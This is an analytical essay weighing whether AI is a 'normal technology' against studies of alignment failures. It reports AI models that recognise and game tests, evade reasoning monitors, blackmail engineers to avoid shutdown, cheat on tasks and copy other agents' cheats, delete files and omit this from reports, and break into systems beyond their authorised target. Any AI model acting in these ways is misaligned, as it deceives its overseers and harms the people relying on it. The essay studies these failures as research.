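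Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or miss many criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they work whoever or whatever wrote the email. They think such defences would also protect people from a misaligned AI.

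Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend limiting each AI system used at work to the access its job requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically if it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because the person would end up approving everything without thinking, or a competitor without such checks would win the business. They also warn that relying on a model's own judgement can increase the danger, because judging whether a request is harmless would require knowing a lot about the user, and therefore access to more private data. Their guide goes further, saying that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

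The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, mainly because they give people time to find something better, but it doubts that they will work on much more capable systems. It draws an analogy from a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else. Organisations that have to worry about foreign intelligence services also try to make sure that their own staff aren't spies, as the CIA must do however good its computer security is.

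The analogy supports checking an AI system's loyalties, but it doesn't show that restrictions are pointless. Spy agencies use both methods because either can fail, and tighter limits on what Ames could see would have reduced the damage he did after he passed the lie detector test. Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't against alignment. They disagree with the AI Futures Project about which method to depend on when we can't fully trust either.

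The AI Futures Project has a stronger objection to using AI as a defence, which is that the defender's AI and the attacker's might make a deal if both are misaligned. An AI system capable enough to guard against a superintelligence might have interests of its own, which an email filter does not. The phishing example therefore works best for defences that are much simpler than the system they guard against, and such defences may be the easiest for a capable system to get around.

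Someone also has to build the defences and keep them in place. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the pressure to do so to come from market forces, with regulators filling the gaps. They point out that Waymo, the self-driving company with the most cautious reputation, is also the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving business. But they admit that social media companies neglected safety and suffered little for it. They explain that a car crash is easy to trace to the car, whereas researchers still argue about what harm social media does. If they are right, visibly unreliable AI should lose customers, but a system that does excellent work and hides its faults may gain them.

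### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that more research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and more measurements settled whether it would hit. But if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, measurements are unlikely to settle the question, because the outcome depends on decisions that people haven't made yet.

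The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 were below 16%, and a quarter were above 40%. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection, that AI risk looks more like nuclear war than like an asteroid, because it depends on how billions of future decisions about AI turn out.

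Probably both kinds of uncertainty apply. Research might settle whether a certain way of training AI produces systems that seek power, but whether companies will use that method anyway depends on decisions they haven't made. The asteroid comparison also leaves out the possibility that an AI system behaves well only while people are watching. An asteroid stays on the same course whether or not astronomers are watching it, so their measurements are reliable, but more observation of such an AI system may make the risk look like zero when it isn't.

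A risk can be worth preparing for even if it might turn out to be zero. The AI Futures Project cites the economist Tyler Cowen's column of 3 March 2020 on two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extended the growth curve and expected a pandemic, while others thought the worst cases unlikely because the world usually doesn't change very fast. The group complains that people who are very unsure about a danger often act as if they were sure there was none. But one example can't show how often such fears come true, as the group partly admits by mentioning the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet.

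Narayanan and Kapoor don't want policymakers to ignore the risk, and they recommend several measures that should help whoever is right, such as requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Whether AI counts as a normal technology matters when two aims conflict. For instance, releasing models openly would spread power more widely, but they say it might also make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously favour open release for now. Someone who thought the risk of losing control was substantial would probably oppose it.

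### Two predictions about human limits

External defences are safer if no AI system can easily outwit or talk round the people who run them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most real-world tasks AI won't leave people far behind, as it has in chess. They offer two predictions:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software tools.
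- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

They expect this because much of what happens in the world is random, and they think good human forecasters are already close to the best anyone could do. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Observers in the 1980s might have thought that professional pundits had reached the limit, but Philip Tetlock's research then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and forecasters have since improved on their results by combining many people's estimates.

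*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events are already falsifying both predictions. For forecasting, it cites Forecasting Research Institute figures showing that AI models have overtaken the median member of the public but still trail superforecasters by about 20%. At the recent rate of progress, they would catch up by mid-2027. These figures don't refute the prediction, though further progress may soon do so. Catching up wouldn't be enough, because Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better. The institute's questions also cover subjects other than geopolitics, such as economic statistics.

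The evidence on persuasion tests the prediction less directly. The essay cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, debated people one to one. When it had personal information about them, it was more persuasive than a human opponent most of the time. But people lose nothing by changing their minds about a debating topic. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised tests like this. They objected to one in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. The essay also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. If the chatbots contributed, AI can influence people to do terrible things, but these cases don't show that it does so better than a skilled human manipulator. The prediction therefore remains largely untested.

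Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can't be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers with the history of chess. In 1996 the chess master David Levy predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 but lost the rematch a year later. He then argued for about twenty years that a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone. According to the essay, the person had stopped adding anything to the computer's play by about 2013.

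Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because it rewards fast calculation. But AI has also far surpassed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, and it has proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. Neither task is mainly about speed. The chess example also shows why treating people and AI as one team is a poor guide to safety. A person who always plays the computer's move will do as well as the computer, but the computer makes all the decisions.

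### How the view has developed

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis as the modest claim that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They said many readers would find this almost a tautology, and that they weren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Even if AI did learn to improve itself, they argued, it couldn't remove limits such as laws, budgets and restricted access by improving its own design. But in a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

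Narayanan (2026) gave this condition much more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. The first of his three main points was that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but said he wasn't losing sleep over it. So Narayanan accepts that AI could cross a threshold beyond which past technologies stop being a good guide, and his dispute with the AI Futures Project is now partly about how likely that is.

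In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to give people early warning. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They list alignment as one of a broad set of defences and say that resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, should be central because it is the most neglected.

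Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions. Kapoor and colleagues now say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". These statements are compatible, since the first was mainly about restricting AI development and the second is about reforming the institutions around it. But the later position would require governments to do much more.

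The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) defends the normal-technology view in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. It argues that limiting who can have powerful AI creates a single point of failure, while resilience spreads protection across society. But it concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warns that without that investment they may have to take more onerous and less effective measures. The view therefore describes how society could be safe but gives little assurance that this will happen.

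### Continuity without reassurance

Other scholars also think AI continues a long history, without concluding that it is safe. The political scientist Henry Farrell describes the debate in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) as one about "speed and shoggoths". Shoggoths are monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that have become a nickname for AI with an alien mind. Farrell thinks the debate leaves out most of what matters.

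In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI with markets and bureaucracies. All three compress an enormous amount of information into something people can use. A price sums up the supply and demand for wheat, a census category sums up a household, and a language model sums up patterns in the text it learned from. Each summary leaves things out, and people then fight over who loses as a result. The paper builds on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which they wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans. Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see today's models as self-motivated agents in the making.

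If the normal-technology view is right, strategic behaviour around AI comes mainly from people. Its proponents expect officials to try to influence what an AI system reports about them, as Chinese provincial officials have manipulated economic statistics. But a system may not need motives to cause the problems alignment researchers fear. A chess program sets traps without wanting anything, and Ofria's simulated organisms evolved to fool his tests without any intelligence. It therefore matters less whether a language model is really an agent than whether training can teach it to act like one.

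Farrell and Shalizi also explain why a good record can mislead people even if a system never deceives anyone. Developers train a model to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare cases for better ones in common cases. Suppose 1% of cases are rare, and a model gets 2% of the common cases and 10% of the rare ones wrong. A new version gets 1% of the common cases and 50% of the rare ones wrong. Its overall error rate is lower, at about 1.5% instead of 2.1%, so it looks better, although it is five times worse in rare cases. The model's output may not show that a case is rare, and the first time people trust a system with great power is a rare case almost by definition.

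Familiar social technologies have not always been safe either. Farrell and Shalizi write that officials in Maoist China exaggerated the size of harvests, so the central authorities took the crops and left more than 30 million people to starve. Even if AI is just another bureaucracy, it could still contribute to a disaster on that scale.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised Perrow's theory with Dulac and Marais, comes to a similar conclusion from system safety, which treats accidents as failures of a whole system rather than just its parts. In 1993 she and Clark Turner published an investigation of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. An earlier model contained some of the same programming errors, but its separate safety circuits and mechanical locks prevented them from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left some of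 this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

The earlier machine is good evidence for defences outside the software, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But those defences also hid the software's errors, so the software seemed reliable when it was the hardware that prevented harm. Effective restrictions on an AI system could likewise make it seem safer than it is, and its owners might then remove the restrictions because nothing had ever gone wrong.

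Leveson applies the ordinary standards of safety engineering to AI and concludes that nobody can assure its safety in the most critical uses. These standards require engineers to identify what a system must never do and show that the design prevents it. Good average performance doesn't show this, and engineers can't easily show it another way because AI models are opaque. So someone can believe that AI differs from other software only in degree and still refuse to let it control a reactor. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that organisations will be slow to use AI for such purposes, and Leveson's conclusion is a reason for them to be slow.

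### What the view does to compounding

Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that the features of AI can make one another worse. They accept that opaque models are harder to test and that some models deceive. They answer that if no AI system has enough power to do irretrievable harm, developers can survive a failure, learn from it and try again, even if the system was opaque and deceptive. The interaction between opacity and deception would still cause accidents, but it would matter much less.

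This approach has an advantage over testing whether a system is aligned. A company can test a restriction by having its best hackers or an AI system try to break through it, without knowing what the restricted system would do if left alone. But the test shows only that the restriction holds against attackers about as good as the ones who tried, and rapid progress keeps producing better ones. An AI system told to attack the restriction might also hold back to hide its abilities.

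The view's own remedies can also conflict. Trying systems on minor tasks means giving more power to those with good records, while external defences depend on withholding power. In the earlier example, a waiting system has a perfect record after 500 tasks, so it is among the first systems to which a company would give more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that letting AI complete larger tasks from start to finish will be "an ever-present temptation", though they expect the risks to discourage people from giving up too much control.

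The risks will discourage only people who can see them. A company whose AI agent deletes a customer's files will probably restrict it, but a company whose agent has worked flawlessly for two years has little reason to keep restrictions that have never stopped anything. To keep the risk low, the company would have to maintain some limits regardless of the agent's record. Banks do this with the two-person rule for large payments, which applies to even their most trusted employees. For an AI system, a person or a very different system would have to give the second approval.

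## What tests of current AI systems show about compounding

Researchers can't yet test a superintelligence, but they can test whether the distinctive features of today's AI systems compound. If they do, a remedy for one feature should work less well where another is strong. For example, training a model not to deceive people should reduce deception less than it appears to if the model can recognise a test. If AI differs from other technology only in degree, developers should be able to reduce the faults they find with better data, better tests and closer monitoring, and the improvement should carry over to situations they didn't train for.

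These predictions are inferences from the two positions, and a falling failure rate does little to distinguish between the positions. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weak systems and improve them, so he could expect many rates to fall. A more informative test would measure how well a remedy works at two levels of some other feature. Suppose training removes 90% of a model's deceptions when the model can't recognise tests, but only 50% when it can. The ability to recognise tests has then reduced the remedy's effect by almost half. If training removes 90% either way, the two features are separate problems. Few studies have exactly this design, but several come close.

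### Tests that models can recognise

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They gave the model written principles against deceiving people and trained it to reason about them before acting. In 26 tests that differed from the training, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

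That is about 97% fewer failures, a result Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if deception is an engineering problem. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied the model's awareness of being tested, they found that this awareness made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it explained part of the drop in failures.

A rough calculation limits how large that part could be. If the trained model recognised a fraction r of the tests and always behaved well in those, its rate of covert actions in the other tests was

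0.4% / (1 − r)

If r is 41%, that rate is 0.7%, still far below 13%. If r is 90%, it is 4%. Recognition could explain the whole fall only if r was about 97% and the untrained model had recognised no tests. That seems high for a model from 2025, so the training probably caused much of the fall. The argument would be weaker for a model that recognised tests more often.

There is also some direct evidence that the two features interact. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a later paper from the same two organisations, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall that the 2025 training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They call this evidence preliminary.

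Measuring evaluation awareness has since become standard. Nolan (2025), in *I think you’re testing me*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. A year later, according to the news site Forkast, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Such figures can be too low because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

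OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is the safety report for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. It left known obstacles out of reports on its work more often, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

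Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. An unchanged score could hide worsening behaviour. A model that misbehaves in 2% of all tests and recognises 40% of them misbehaves in 3.3% of the tests it doesn't recognise. If its successor also scores 2% but recognises 60%, that rate rises to 5%. This assumes that models always behave well when they recognise a test. If they often suspect a test and misbehave anyway, an unchanged score means that behaviour has stayed roughly the same.

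Someone who trusts ordinary engineering can point to a different result, in which one safeguard improved as another weakened. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to interpret, but that monitors watching only its actions did better than they had with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz agrees that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage, "for now". Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warned that companies could make a model's reasoning useless to read if they let more of it happen in a form that isn't text.

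### Looking inside the model

If developers could tell from a model's internals whether it took a situation for a test, they could correct for that, and testing would become useful again. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team used steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity inside the network while it runs, to make the model less aware that it was being tested.

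The team didn't need a full explanation of the network for this. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. He leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely and now prefers methods that researchers can test on practical tasks.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably see giving up on a complete explanation as the situation they describe, in which people build something they can't read and fall behind in trying to read it. An engineer might answer that a tool can be useful without explaining the whole network. An internal monitor that missed 30% of dangerous faults would still catch 70% of those that behavioural tests let through, if its misses were unrelated to theirs.

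Different safeguards do seem to miss different cases, at least sometimes. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about the training of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of the episodes Anthropic sampled, an internal monitor picked up signs that the model was thinking about its grader, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anyone who read only the written reasoning would have missed these cases. This is a good sign for using several kinds of safeguard, though none of these models was trying very hard to hide from the internal monitor.

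### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. The two tendencies lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right thing, just as going for the coin and going to the end of the level did in CoinRun when the coin was at the end.

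The obvious way to test whether a model aims to satisfy the grader or the user is to write in the prompt that the two want different things. Højmark and colleagues found that models could recognize this as a test. One model chose the user's preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Its awareness of being evaluated spoiled a test of what it was aiming for, as we would expect if the compounding argument is right.

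The researchers got around this by giving two copies of the same model different beliefs before the test. They trained each copy on a large set of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

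They first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, such as users or the company's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to early and late versions of o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
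|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. Tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, showed the same trend over the training run, though more strongly in some than in others. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users or the company, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

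The training that made o3 more capable also made it more attentive to its grader, and such a model can pass an alignment test without sharing its developers' aims. This is perhaps the best evidence for compounding in a real system. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would solve the problem, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score as well as an aligned model, leaving training nothing to penalise.

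But the same study shows that engineers can work around evaluation awareness. It defeated their simple test, so they built one that didn't depend on hiding anything in the prompt, and developers can now measure reward-seeking during training. The late version of o3 also hadn't been given the safety training that a released model would get, so the study doesn't show how much of the problem ordinary safety training would remove.

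### Training that carries over

Anthropic has studied that kind of training in more detail. In 2025 it found that leading models sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. Before the training, its average rate of misbehaviour over three such dilemmas was 22%.

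Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. They call it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

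A different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked better. These examples never put the model itself in a dilemma, yet they reduced its misbehaviour in the original test just as much, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better in the separate audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the misbehaviour rate went back up to 19%.

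An engineer would find this episode familiar. Anthropic concluded that its original safety training consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered models that act on their own. It tried a fix, found with an independent test that the fix was superficial, and looked for a better one. It has used the new methods in its products since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original dilemmas.

The superficial fix also matters for the other side's case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Anyone who had only the blackmail test would have thought the two models equally safe. Developers therefore need tests they haven't trained on, and a test can no longer serve this purpose once they train directly against it.

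Evaluation awareness may complicate these results too. Kutasov and colleagues tested models whose main training predated the publication of the dilemmas, so that training couldn't have included them, but the models could still have identified the situations as likely tests.

Kutasov and colleagues write that they don't yet know whether their methods will keep working on more capable models. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they say that aligning superintelligent models remains an unsolved problem. A July 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes new cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code or helped with fraud.

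### Failures with a score and failures without one

If AI can do alignment research, developers may be able to fix faults much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery, invented facts and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They could propose any training method that took about half an hour on one chip, as long as it didn't copy a stronger model or use the test data.

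Each method's score combined three to five tests, and a model had to improve on all of them to score above zero. The researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on that hidden test. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas. Each person had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human participants closed 20%.

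The comparison favours the agents. They could try an idea, look at the score and try again, while the people submitted one idea without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Even allowing for this, the agents took a few days to do a job that might take a researcher weeks, at a cost of about four dollars an hour per agent.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the same ten failures, close to the 72% that the released model reached after Anthropic's full alignment training. In this small case, a weaker system helped align a stronger one, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt will work when it matters most.

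Some of the agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. The reported results include none of the 39. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their results apply to failures that somebody can already measure. Some faults appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt to fix one would take longer too. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That would widen the gap between the time developers need to fix a fault and the time systems take to outgrow the fix.

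AI does much worse without a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which of two proposals for safety research is better. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and the ratings were far apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

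With 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although they do very well on general tests of agents' abilities.

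Both sides can find support in these two studies. Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that safety research is getting easier for exactly the faults that companies meet in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that the agents succeed where someone has already defined the problem, and that nobody has a metric for whether a superintelligence is safe to run.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could mislead people badly even if no AI system is scheming. If people treat ten studies by copies of one model as independent evidence, they may become far too confident in a dangerous system. Easy copying and a question whose answer people can't check would be enough to cause this compounding, without any deception.

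### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives each model's average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

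GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

Cheating rates vary widely among the leading models, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks that known methods are enough. The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and rates differ almost eightfold among a single company's models. If cheating were a stubborn consequence of how people train AI, we would expect all the leading models to cheat a lot. The spread suggests that developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating if they make it a priority.

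But OpenAI found increased evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate. If Astra recognised 90% of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests and behaved well in those, it would have cheated in 8% of the others, which is no better than Neon's overall rate. It would have to have recognised almost 99% for its cheating rate in the rest to match Gemini 3.8 Flash's overall rate. So the difference between the best and worst models is very probably real, but the differences among the better ones are less certain.

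Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, the security researcher Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts. With no warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. When the instructions included a paragraph with a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when warned, and some of the remaining cheating took a different form.

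Agents that work together are harder to correct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which could see one another's work. Agents rarely cheated alone, but most cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even if it was labeled "rejected". Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with no shared record, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

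Reviewers usually deal with cheating by catching it and rejecting the work. In Vaid's experiments this gave little protection, because other agents had already seen how to cheat. This is a real interaction between a badly specified objective and agents that share what they learn. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, but only 2% of the others did, so hiding rejected work from other agents might stop much of the spread.

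A fix for one incident may not prevent similar ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Astra took unauthorised action more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's own simulations.

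The two results may differ because the simulations differed, but they come from the same model and concern much the same fault. Someone who saw only OpenAI's figure would think the company had solved the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rightly warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Why none of this tests the irretrievable case

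In all these tests, researchers could read the record of a failure afterwards and try again. They had to design the tests this way because the compounding argument depends on three features occurring together, and an experiment can safely combine only two of them, opacity and strategic behaviour.

Current systems are also too weak to produce the missing case by accident. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a fault like a willingness to blackmail did not yet pose a catastrophic risk, because models were not capable enough. The models in these studies could do real damage, but people could stop them and repair the damage.

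A low failure rate is less reassuring when nobody can repair the damage. A covert-action rate of 0.4% is very good for a fault that a company can find and fix. But if a system had 1,000 opportunities to do something irreversible and took each with a probability of 0.4%, the chance that it would take none would be about 2% (0.996¹⁰⁰⁰). Nobody knows whether the rate in such a situation would be 0.4%. It could be zero if the system had thoroughly learned to avoid such actions, or close to 100% if it had behaved well only because somebody was grading it.

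The results on reward-seeking make the second possibility harder to dismiss. A system that seeks its grader's approval has a reason to behave well while the grader can affect it. That reason might disappear once the system could overpower the people who run the grader.

The method Højmark and colleagues used might get researchers somewhat closer. The team suggests it could measure other tendencies that evaluation awareness normally hides. For example, researchers could train a model on documents that convince it that nobody is watching and nobody could undo what it does, then observe how it behaves in a sealed simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to such tricks would still apply, since a model that people can fool this thoroughly is probably weaker than the one they are worried about. But if researchers repeated the experiment on each new generation of models, they would at least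 learn whether good behaviour under that belief was becoming more or less common.
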